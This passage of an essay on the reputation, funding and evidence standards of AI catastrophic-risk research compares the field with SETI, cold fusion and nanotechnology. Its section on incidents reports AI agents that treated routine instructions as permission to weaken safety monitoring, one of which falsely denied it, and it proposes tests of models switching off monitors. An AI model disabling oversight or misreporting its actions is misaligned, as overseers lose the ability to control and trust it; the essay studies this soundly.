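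In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an article in his AI newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Some concluded that nobody should trust safety promises from any AI company. But the old policy had been useful. It led Anthropic to build filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, which it activated in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the original. Laws in California and New York and the European Union's code of practice now require developers to publish plans of this kind, but the promise to pause did not spread in the same way.

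### "Not a safe AI company"

Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. The day before, about 100 prominent people and the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It alleges that the company warns self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", uses "safety branding" to attract investors and staff, and has weakened its safety pledges. It calls on readers to reject the company's attempt to amass power. The centre's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), reported more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November.

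This was boundary work by people in the field against a company that had grown out of it. The signatories included MIRI president Nate Soares, Max Tegmark, Roman Yampolskiy and Huw Price. Émile Torres, whose work on TESCREAL had attacked the movement several of the others belong to, also signed. Constantin (2026) notes in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the signatories also included AI ethicists and "accelerationists", who want AI built as fast as possible.

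A list this broad is impressive but hard to interpret. People who want faster AI and people who want to stop it cannot have the same complaint about Anthropic's pace, and the statement sets no standard for a safe AI company to meet. The 2015 open letter also attracted a wide range of signatories by leaving out what they disagreed about.

The strongest charge is that Anthropic races to build what it warns about. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) describes a gap between the company's safety branding and its conduct, and the centre says that Anthropic presented self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage. The claim that Anthropic weakened its pledges "quietly" is only partly right. It announced the new policy publicly and explained it at length, but never used the word "pause" in the announcement.

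Others in the field disagree with each other about what worried employees should do. Mowshowitz (2026), *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, argues that people helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop, and tell others to stop. Alexander supports a coordinated global pause but opposes relying mainly on individuals and companies to stop unilaterally. Worried employees who stay lend the company their reputation, but if they leave, it will have fewer people like Korbak to explain things to outside auditors.

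### What "AI safety" came to mean

"AI safety" became a respectable name partly because it was vague, and researchers have argued about its meaning ever since. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want it to cover any research project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. They say that many safety researchers would probably accept this definition. But in practice, researchers often treat work on bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal, and tend to describe the field's goal as reducing catastrophic risks from future systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that a broader definition would lead people to judge projects by how much harm they prevent, and would bring experts on present harms into political discussions about safety.

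Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reach a similar conclusion after reviewing 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed. They fear that linking safety too closely with extinction will drive away researchers who doubt that risk, mislead the public and create resistance to safety measures. The largest group of papers dealt with noisy or unusual data, a standard engineering problem. The smallest, on undesirable behaviour, included work on whether a machine would let people correct it or switch it off.

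Their review shows that a great deal of safety research has nothing to do with extinction, but its proportions are a poor guide to the field as a whole. They searched for "robust" as well as "safe" and "align", so they were bound to find many papers on robustness. Their search also ended in November 2023 and left out Less Wrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where much of the work on catastrophic risk appears, as they acknowledge.

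The history of nanotechnology suggests that if safety research is defined broadly, money given for "safety" could go to work other than research on catastrophic risk. A broad definition also doesn't help with safetywashing. Harding and Kirk-Giannini define safety research by its aim, so a project meant to reduce harm would count even if its main effect was to improve a product. However, their definition matches what most people would expect the words to mean.

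Politicians have used the ambiguity too. At Britain's AI safety summit in 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris described a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with fake explicit photographs, and asked, "is that not existential for her?" In *Contesting AI Safety* (2024), Victor Wang calls safety a "boundary object", a sociologists' term for an idea that lets groups cooperate without agreeing on its definition. He compares a 2022 White House document, which treated discrimination as a safety problem, with a California bill concerned mainly with mass casualties and enormous financial damage, and a model could satisfy either and fail the other.

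### Governments change the names

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Those who wanted "safety" to include social harms lost the most, because the institute kept working on catastrophic risk. That July its researchers joined colleagues from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in calling for AI systems whose reasoning people can monitor, and the institute has since funded outside research on alignment. It has also paid close attention to hacking, and in April 2026 it found that an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network, which no model had done before.

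The United States made a similar change later in 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Policy had already changed in January, when President Donald Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI, which covered civil rights and jobs as well as biological weapons. The renamed centre still tested models for threats to national security, but it was also supposed to help American companies compete.

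On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order did not change the legal definition of AI, so it neither created nor removed any duties. But it made a key term in research on catastrophic AI risk less useful. Bostrom had used "superintelligence" for machines far more capable than people. In official language the word now also covers spam filters, so an official who wants to warn about the machines Bostrom described will need another term.

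On the same day, Trump and several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The government was now asking companies for safety teams, although it had dropped the word "safety" from its own institute's name. The auditors will be in an awkward position because they will be inspecting their own clients.

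### Is it capture?

The field has gained much from its ties to companies and governments. METR could investigate a serious accident because OpenAI gave it access. Apollo Research, a non-profit that Balesni helped to start, worked with OpenAI on training that reduced a model's hidden misbehaviour about thirtyfold but did not eliminate it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety plans with risk thresholds. The Singularity Institute could not have asked for any of this in 2012, because hardly anybody in industry or government was listening.

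This field is only partly captured, if capture means losing control of its name, money or agenda. Governments now control some of its vocabulary, and companies strongly influence its agenda, but its money comes from too many sources for any one of them to direct it.

An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, proposes a stricter test, under which a group counts as captured once its funding makes it less able to produce findings that threaten the funder. This holds even if the funder behaves well and the group has nothing damaging to report. A research institute that a drug company pays to evaluate its medicines has this problem even when the medicines work. The essay applies the test to safety groups that depend on money made from Anthropic, and the share sale has made this concern more pressing.

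The test identifies a real danger but is almost impossible to pass, since any funder might in theory discourage criticism. Looking at what groups with these ties have done is more useful. Tallinn invested in Anthropic, was one of MIRI's main early funders and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, yet the heads of MIRI and the institute signed the statement against the company. So did the executive director of Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley, which Open Philanthropy's money helped to start. These signatures are hard to explain if Anthropic's investors control the field, though a small group that needs its next grant may be less outspoken than the leaders of these well-known organisations.

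"Capture" describes AI companies' own safety teams better than it describes the whole field. These teams work for an employer that chooses their projects, owns the models they study and can dismiss them if it decides they have told an outsider too much. The field as a whole is more accurately described as dependent, because independent researchers can still publish findings that embarrass a company but often need that company's permission to get the evidence.

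## Which strategies suit research on catastrophic AI risk

Researchers in all four fields have renamed their work, kept away from embarrassing people, looked for strong patrons and made smaller claims, though not always deliberately and rarely with the same result.

| | SETI | Cold fusion | Nanotechnology | AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New names | "Technosignatures" helped to open NASA's grant calls | Funders soon recognised "LENR" as cold fusion | Drexler's later terms won a few small projects | "AI safety" made it easier for academics to join |
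| Distancing | Avoided ufology, but the jokes continued | Hard to do, because the founders made the central claim | Scientists dropped Drexler and his question | Researchers left transhumanism behind but kept the question |
| Patrons | Much praise, little public money | Google's interest attracted other funders | A large government programme, mostly for other work | Universities, then companies and governments |
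| Smaller claims | Limits on how common transmitters are | Electrochemistry can change fusion rates | Designed proteins | Misbehaviour in existing models |

### New names

New names have helped most when the audience had no settled opinion and somebody was already willing to pay. NASA invited proposals for SETI research under the name "technosignatures" after the House threatened to make it fund such work. The name "LENR" (low-energy nuclear reactions) helped cold fusion less because most physicists had already made up their minds. "AI safety" started with an advantage in 2015 because most machine-learning researchers had not yet taken sides and new grants were available.

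That advantage has gone, because ministers and investors now know the subject well. The problem today is that "AI safety", like "nanotechnology", covers much besides the original question. But while most nanoscientists did not want anyone to study Drexler's machines, many people who work on AI safety do want somebody to study catastrophes.

Researchers who study catastrophic AI risk might now use plain terms for it, unlike the Singularity Institute, which chose a vague name in 2013. "Loss of control", for example, makes clear to funders what their money is for, as "technosignatures" does. It sounds more alarming than "safety", but that matters less now that most Americans tell pollsters they are worried about AI.

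### Distance from the founders

Nanoscientists could drop Drexler with little loss because they had their own science and did not need his question. The computer scientists who took up AI risk, such as Russell and Bengio, adopted the founders' central question, whether AI might escape human control, but not their transhumanism. Researchers can therefore disown an old Extropian email, or the manners of some Less Wrong users, and still study that question. In this respect AI risk research is in a better position than Drexler's field was.

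Researchers who worry about their field's reputation may also keep quiet about its dangers. *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, by the research group AI Impacts, describes a case in SETI. Around 2005 some SETI enthusiasts wanted to send messages into space as well as listen, and others feared this would attract hostile attention. David Brin, a science fiction author who shared that fear, wrote that he and others had asked for a conference and that most of their colleagues had ignored them. He considered telling journalists but preferred to settle the matter among colleagues, because publicity could damage SETI as a whole. In 2007 a committee of the International Academy of Astronautics drafted a rule that an international body should decide whether to transmit. The academy never adopted it, and the dispute was still open when AI Impacts wrote about it in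 late 2023.

Nobody knows whether anyone exists to receive such a message, but Brin's reluctance is understandable in a field Congress had already ridiculed once. AI researchers have shown some of the same caution. The mild wording Russell and his co-authors chose in 2015 helped bring in sceptics, but it also made the worry easy to overlook.

### Patrons, and a warning from the Cold War

SETI and cold fusion won some encouragement from expert panels but little public money. AI risk researchers got both praise and money, but some of their funders are building the technology the researchers warn about, which was not true of the other three fields. An AI company may lose a product if its own researchers find that it is dangerous, whereas NASA would have lost nothing if SETI had found a signal.

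A closer precedent is the physicists who advised the US government on nuclear weapons, the subject of *Strange Stability*, a book by the Harvard historian of science Benjamin Wilson. They favoured arms control, which for them meant keeping large arsenals as a deterrent and stabilising the balance between the two sides. In Harvard Gazette's *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were* (2025), Wilson argues that they "wore a progressive face" but ended up protecting existing institutions and closing off more radical change. According to Skipped History's *Preparing for Peace by Preparing for Nuclear War*, an interview with Wilson, people with no training in nuclear strategy invented the idea of "strategic stability" in the 1950s. The advisers also had money at stake. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *Strange Stability*, those who warned the public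 were also developing weapons for private companies and federal projects.

The physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin became famous for opposing an anti-missile system in *Scientific American* in 1968. *Strange Stability* (Matias, 2026), an essay on what Wilson's book implies for AI, retells the book's account of how they submitted a draft in favour of the weapon and the magazine's editors steered them towards the opposite conclusion. Younger scientists then took them as models of the independent expert, unaware that both had contracts with weapons makers. Wilson calls the policy that suited such people "development without deployment". It let scientists oppose putting a weapon into service while supporting, and being paid for, the research behind it.

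Matias, who campaigns for research independent of the technology industry, suspects that "safety" and "alignment" are now used as "stability" was, so that insiders who can define the word can steer the policy. He adds that experts have most influence over dangers that have not yet happened, because officials have little but forecasts to rely on. He says he is no historian, and admits that his own remedy, stable jobs for independent evaluators, is also an argument about who should get money.

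AI is uncomfortably similar, because some of the people who warn about advanced AI also build it, and argue that building it is how the world will learn to make it safe. Their ties are much more open than Bethe's and Garwin's were, since it is publicly known who works for Anthropic and that Tallinn invested in it. Openness lets outsiders discount what people with a stake in AI say, but it doesn't remove the stake. Wilson's history can't show how the arms race would have gone without the advisers, who may have prevented something worse. But it does give a reason to judge insiders by whether their patrons ever give anything up because of their advice. If a safety team has never delayed a product, it may have no influence, or the products may all have been safe.

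### A reference experiment for AI risk

AI researchers should find it easier than cold fusion researchers did to produce a reference experiment, one that works in any competent laboratory, because they can copy a model exactly and send it to their critics. Palladium electrodes all differ slightly, which gave cold fusion's defenders an excuse whenever a replication failed.

A good candidate would be an experiment that tests whether a model interferes with the people overseeing it. The researchers would publish the model, its instructions and its permissions. They would define in advance what counts as interference, such as switching off a monitor the model had been told to leave alone, and predict how often it would happen. As a control, they would give the model the same task with no monitor in its way. If several teams with no stake in the answer got similar rates, the result would be secure,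 and sceptics could dispute only what it meant.

This would show that a danger exists. A developer who calls a system safe has to show that no danger exists, which Navaie argues takes much stronger evidence. Designers of airliners aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, but Navaie offers this only as an analogy, because AI has no comparable accident statistics and its conditions of use keep changing. Even a looser standard would require a lot of testing. By the 3/*n* rule for empty SETI searches, a team needs about three million runs without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below one in a million. Those runs are weak evidence if the model can tell that it is being tested, as some models apparently can. Researchers will therefore find it easier to refute a claim of safety than to prove one.

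### What the incidents prove

Researchers can now also cite real incidents as well as experiments. By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Four days later it described two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported that the company thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

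Nobody can now call misbehaving agents purely hypothetical. But the argument that AI could destroy civilisation has several steps, and these cases bear on them unequally:

1. AI agents sometimes take harmful actions that nobody authorised.
2. They sometimes evade or mislead the people overseeing them.
3. Far more capable agents will do the same, and people will be unable to stop them.
4. The result will be a catastrophe for civilisation.

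The published cases are direct evidence of unauthorised actions. They are weaker evidence of deception, because a false denial may be a mistake rather than an attempt to hide what happened. They provide little evidence on whether people could stop a much more capable system, since people discovered these actions and the damage was limited.

Suppose someone gives each step an even chance of being true if the steps before it are true. The whole argument then has a probability of about 6 per cent, which rises to 25 per cent if the incidents make the first two steps certain. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how an incident can reasonably increase a person's fear of extinction without reducing the largest uncertainties. A stolen password is not proof of a coming takeover, just as the recent ion-beam experiments are not proof of excess heat.

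The count of 19 is also hard to interpret because OpenAI chose which cases to publish, and nobody outside the company knows how many tasks its agents completed without trouble. A higher count next year could mean worse agents, more agents or OpenAI disclosing more cases. Aviation has a better measure, the rate of accidents per flight. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price estimates that there is about one serious accident in every 10 million commercial flights, which he can do only because both flights and accidents are counted.

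### Why the stakes should affect the standard of proof

Nobody will be able to test the last two steps decisively until it is too late to use the answer, so people have to decide how seriously to take them without such a test. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, the philosopher of science Heather Douglas (2000) developed an argument about how to make such decisions, using the philosopher Carl Hempel's idea of inductive risk. A scientist may accept a false hypothesis or reject a true one. Evidence can never fully rule out either error, so the scientist needs some view of which would be worse.

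Her main example is research on dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals. Researchers give dioxin to some laboratory animals and compare them with others that get none. Some animals in both groups develop cancer, so the researchers must decide how large a difference between the groups counts as an effect. If they set a strict standard, they will rarely judge a harmless chemical dangerous, but they will more often judge a dangerous one safe. A lax standard has the opposite result. They can reduce both errors only with a better test, such as one that uses more animals. Choosing the standard for a given test therefore means judging whether unnecessary regulation is worse than preventable cancer.

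Douglas thinks that values help to settle how much evidence is enough. They have no place in the evidence itself, so a possibility is not more likely to be true because it is frightening.

The philosophers Richard Jeffrey and Ernan McMullin thought that scientists should leave such judgements to whoever applies the science. Douglas answers that people treat scientists' claims as authoritative, and that scientists make many of the important choices long before a decision-maker sees the result. An AI researcher who records an agent's false denial as an error rather than a lie has made such a choice, and a minister who reads the summary will never know about it. In a 2017 CSER lecture in Cambridge, *Responsibility and Inequality in a Risky World*, Douglas accepted that scientists can share responsibility for thinking through such risks, but argued that they can never hand all of it over.

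Price's slogan for this is "Big bang, low bar", meaning that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He points out that institutions already work this way. Hospital emergency departments admit many people with harmless chest pains to avoid sending home one with a heart attack, and criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. He uses the 1986 launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* to show what happens when an institution ignores this principle. The day before the launch, engineers warned that cold could make the rocket seals fail. Their managers first agreed, then overruled them after NASA objected, and seven people died. NASA's management had aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but Richard Feynman found that its engineers put the risk at about one in 100.

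Price concludes that people who want to set aside the risk of an AI catastrophe carry the heavier burden of proof. They need good evidence that it won't happen, not just a lack of good evidence that it will. Messinger and colleagues similarly argue that the energy department's 1989 panel, which found no convincing evidence for cold fusion, should have asked whether there was convincing evidence against it. This reasoning goes too far if it means that we should accept a claim until somebody disproves it. It is much more reasonable as a rule for deciding which claims to investigate, since investigating a claim doesn't mean accepting it.

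### A room for mavericks

At a workshop at Trinity College, Cambridge, from 28 to 30 April 2017, Price and his colleagues tried to work out how to give unpopular ideas such a hearing. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) organised it with When Experts Disagree, a Dublin project on disagreement between experts. Philosophers, including Douglas, heard researchers whom the organisers called their mavericks describe working in controversial fields. CSER's invitation, *Risk & the Culture of Science*, asked how to protect useful outsiders from "science's own immune system". The organisers hoped to design a "maverick room" later, a safe space for fringe ideas. The version on When Experts Disagree's site, *Risk & The Culture of Science* (2017), sensibly added the question "would this actually help?"

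Scientists' resistance to unorthodox ideas also keeps out bad ones, so a maverick room would need someone to decide who gets in. Price's own record shows how difficult that is. He bet several critics, at long odds, that at least one of two inventors, Andrea Rossi and Robert Godes, would produce fairly convincing evidence of a working cold fusion device within three years. In 2019 three physicists acting as judges ruled that neither had. Price says the judges were more open than some of his opponents to the idea that the field deserved serious attention. He thought a 5 per cent chance that the field was right should be enough to justify that attention.

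He later recommended more modest measures than a special room. He wanted scientists to learn a memorable version of Douglas's principle, notice when reputation was influencing them, and stop using words such as "crank" and "crackpot", which he calls epistemic slurs. People can repeat these insults without being able to follow the scientific argument, and can keep repeating them after the evidence that once seemed to justify them no longer holds up.

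### When is a study worth its cost?

A simple calculation shows how low the bar might be. Suppose a study costs $10 million and, if an alarming claim is true, will avert a loss of $100 billion. The study is worth funding if the probability *p* that the claim is true satisfies

*p* × $100 billion > $10 million

which means any probability above 0.01 per cent, or one in 10,000. The cost is realistic. A report that Price quotes put Google's spending on its cold fusion research at $10 million. At his 5 per cent threshold, a study that expensive would pay for itself if it promised a benefit of only $200 million.

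The example assumes that the study will find the right answer, that people will act on it, and that their action will work and cost nothing. It also assumes that the loss really would be $100 billion, that the funder has no better use for the money and that a false alarm does no harm. Each assumption makes the bar look lower than it is. If *C* is the cost of the study, *L* the loss and *s* the chance that the study averts the loss when the claim is true, the bar becomes

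*p* > *C* / (*s* × *L*)

The threshold rises to 0.1 per cent if *s* is one in ten and to 1 per cent if *s* is one in 100.

Anyone can lower the probability needed to justify research by imagining a bigger disaster. With a loss of $100 trillion, the original study would be worth funding at odds of one in 10 million. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem "Pascal's mugging", after a story in which a stranger extracts money by promising an enormous reward. Price replies that it hardly applies to AI, because the probabilities that experts give are far from tiny. He is right about the figures, but AI Impacts notes that researchers have no agreed way to calculate them. When the scientists who built the atomic bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, they could at least calculate the answer from known physics. Estimates for AI range from about 1 per cent to near certainty,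 which means that much of the variation must come from the people making them.

Very small estimates are unreliable too. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) argues that anyone assessing a rare disaster has to allow for the chance that the theory, model or calculation behind the estimate is wrong. Suppose a critic is 99 per cent sure of an argument that an AI catastrophe is impossible, and would put the risk at 2 per cent if that argument were wrong. The critic should still put the overall risk at 0.02 per cent, twice the bar in the first example. This is a good reply to a confident dismissal, but it works equally well for a great many other frightening claims, so a bar of 0.01 per cent would exclude few of them.

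Asking about *s* is a better protection against invented stakes. Anyone can invent a larger disaster, but that doesn't show that the proposed study would help to prevent it. Karnofsky's main doubt about the Singularity Institute was likewise whether its work would help.

A funder with $100 million can pay for only ten such studies, even if more claims qualify. It has to rank them by expected benefit for the money, and some claims that deserve a hearing may not get one. Competent critics are scarcer than money. Some people would rather study the present harms of AI. Price replies that one community should deal with both present harms and catastrophic risks, partly because decisions made now limit what people can do later, but he admits that someone still has to divide up the resources. Funders can ease the problem by starting with a review, costing perhaps $100,000, and paying for the full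 study only if the review finds something. ARPA-E planned its cold fusion work in stages for a similar reason.

Suppose a study has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly confirming a false claim, and responding to the false alarm would cost $1 billion. That adds $50 million to the study's expected cost and raises the minimum probability that would justify it from 0.01 to about 0.06 per cent, which is still low. A false alarm may also damage trust and lead people to ignore the next warning, and that harm is harder to estimate.

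Biologists kept the public's trust after raising an alarm that turned out to be exaggerated. In 1974 a committee under the biochemist Paul Berg asked for a pause in some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because they might create dangerous germs. Other biologists complied, and a conference at Asilomar the next year let most of the work resume under strict rules, which the authorities gradually relaxed as the experiments proved safe. Berg said in 2007 that they had "overestimated the risks" but had been sensible to be careful without data. The biologists had asked for something specific and had changed the rules when the evidence changed. By contrast, years without a catastrophe cannot count against a warning that AI may cause extinction at some unstated time. Researchers' warnings will be easier to believe if they say in advance which results would make them less worried.

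### How far the comparison can go

SETI, cold fusion and nanotechnology are not a representative sample. This report covers them because their troubles are famous and well documented, and it leaves out fields that lost a bad reputation quietly or disappeared before anyone wrote their history. Other cases might suggest other lessons. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren were ridiculed for saying that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers, then won a Nobel Prize for it. Someone who built the comparison around them would probably recommend good evidence and patience. Muehlhauser looked at a different set of fields and was very uncertain about the warnings he drew.

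Three cases are also too few to separate the effects of four strategies, especially since researchers often used several at once. We cannot know whether NASA would have funded the same searches in 2018 under the name "SETI", or how AI researchers would have treated Bostrom's book if neural networks had stopped improving in 2013. Participants' memories help, but people do not always know what changed their minds.

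The greatest difficulty is still that the fields' central claims differ in whether they are true and in how anyone could find out. Persistence looks admirable in SETI astronomers and stubborn in cold fusion researchers mainly because of what most scientists believe about the physics. From these histories alone, an observer in 2012 could not have said which group Yudkowsky resembled.

Researchers on AI risk are also unusual in hoping that their prediction will fail. If their work helps to prevent a catastrophe, there may be no evidence that one was ever likely, and critics could call the effort a false alarm. SETI astronomers and cold fusion researchers could expect success to prove them right.
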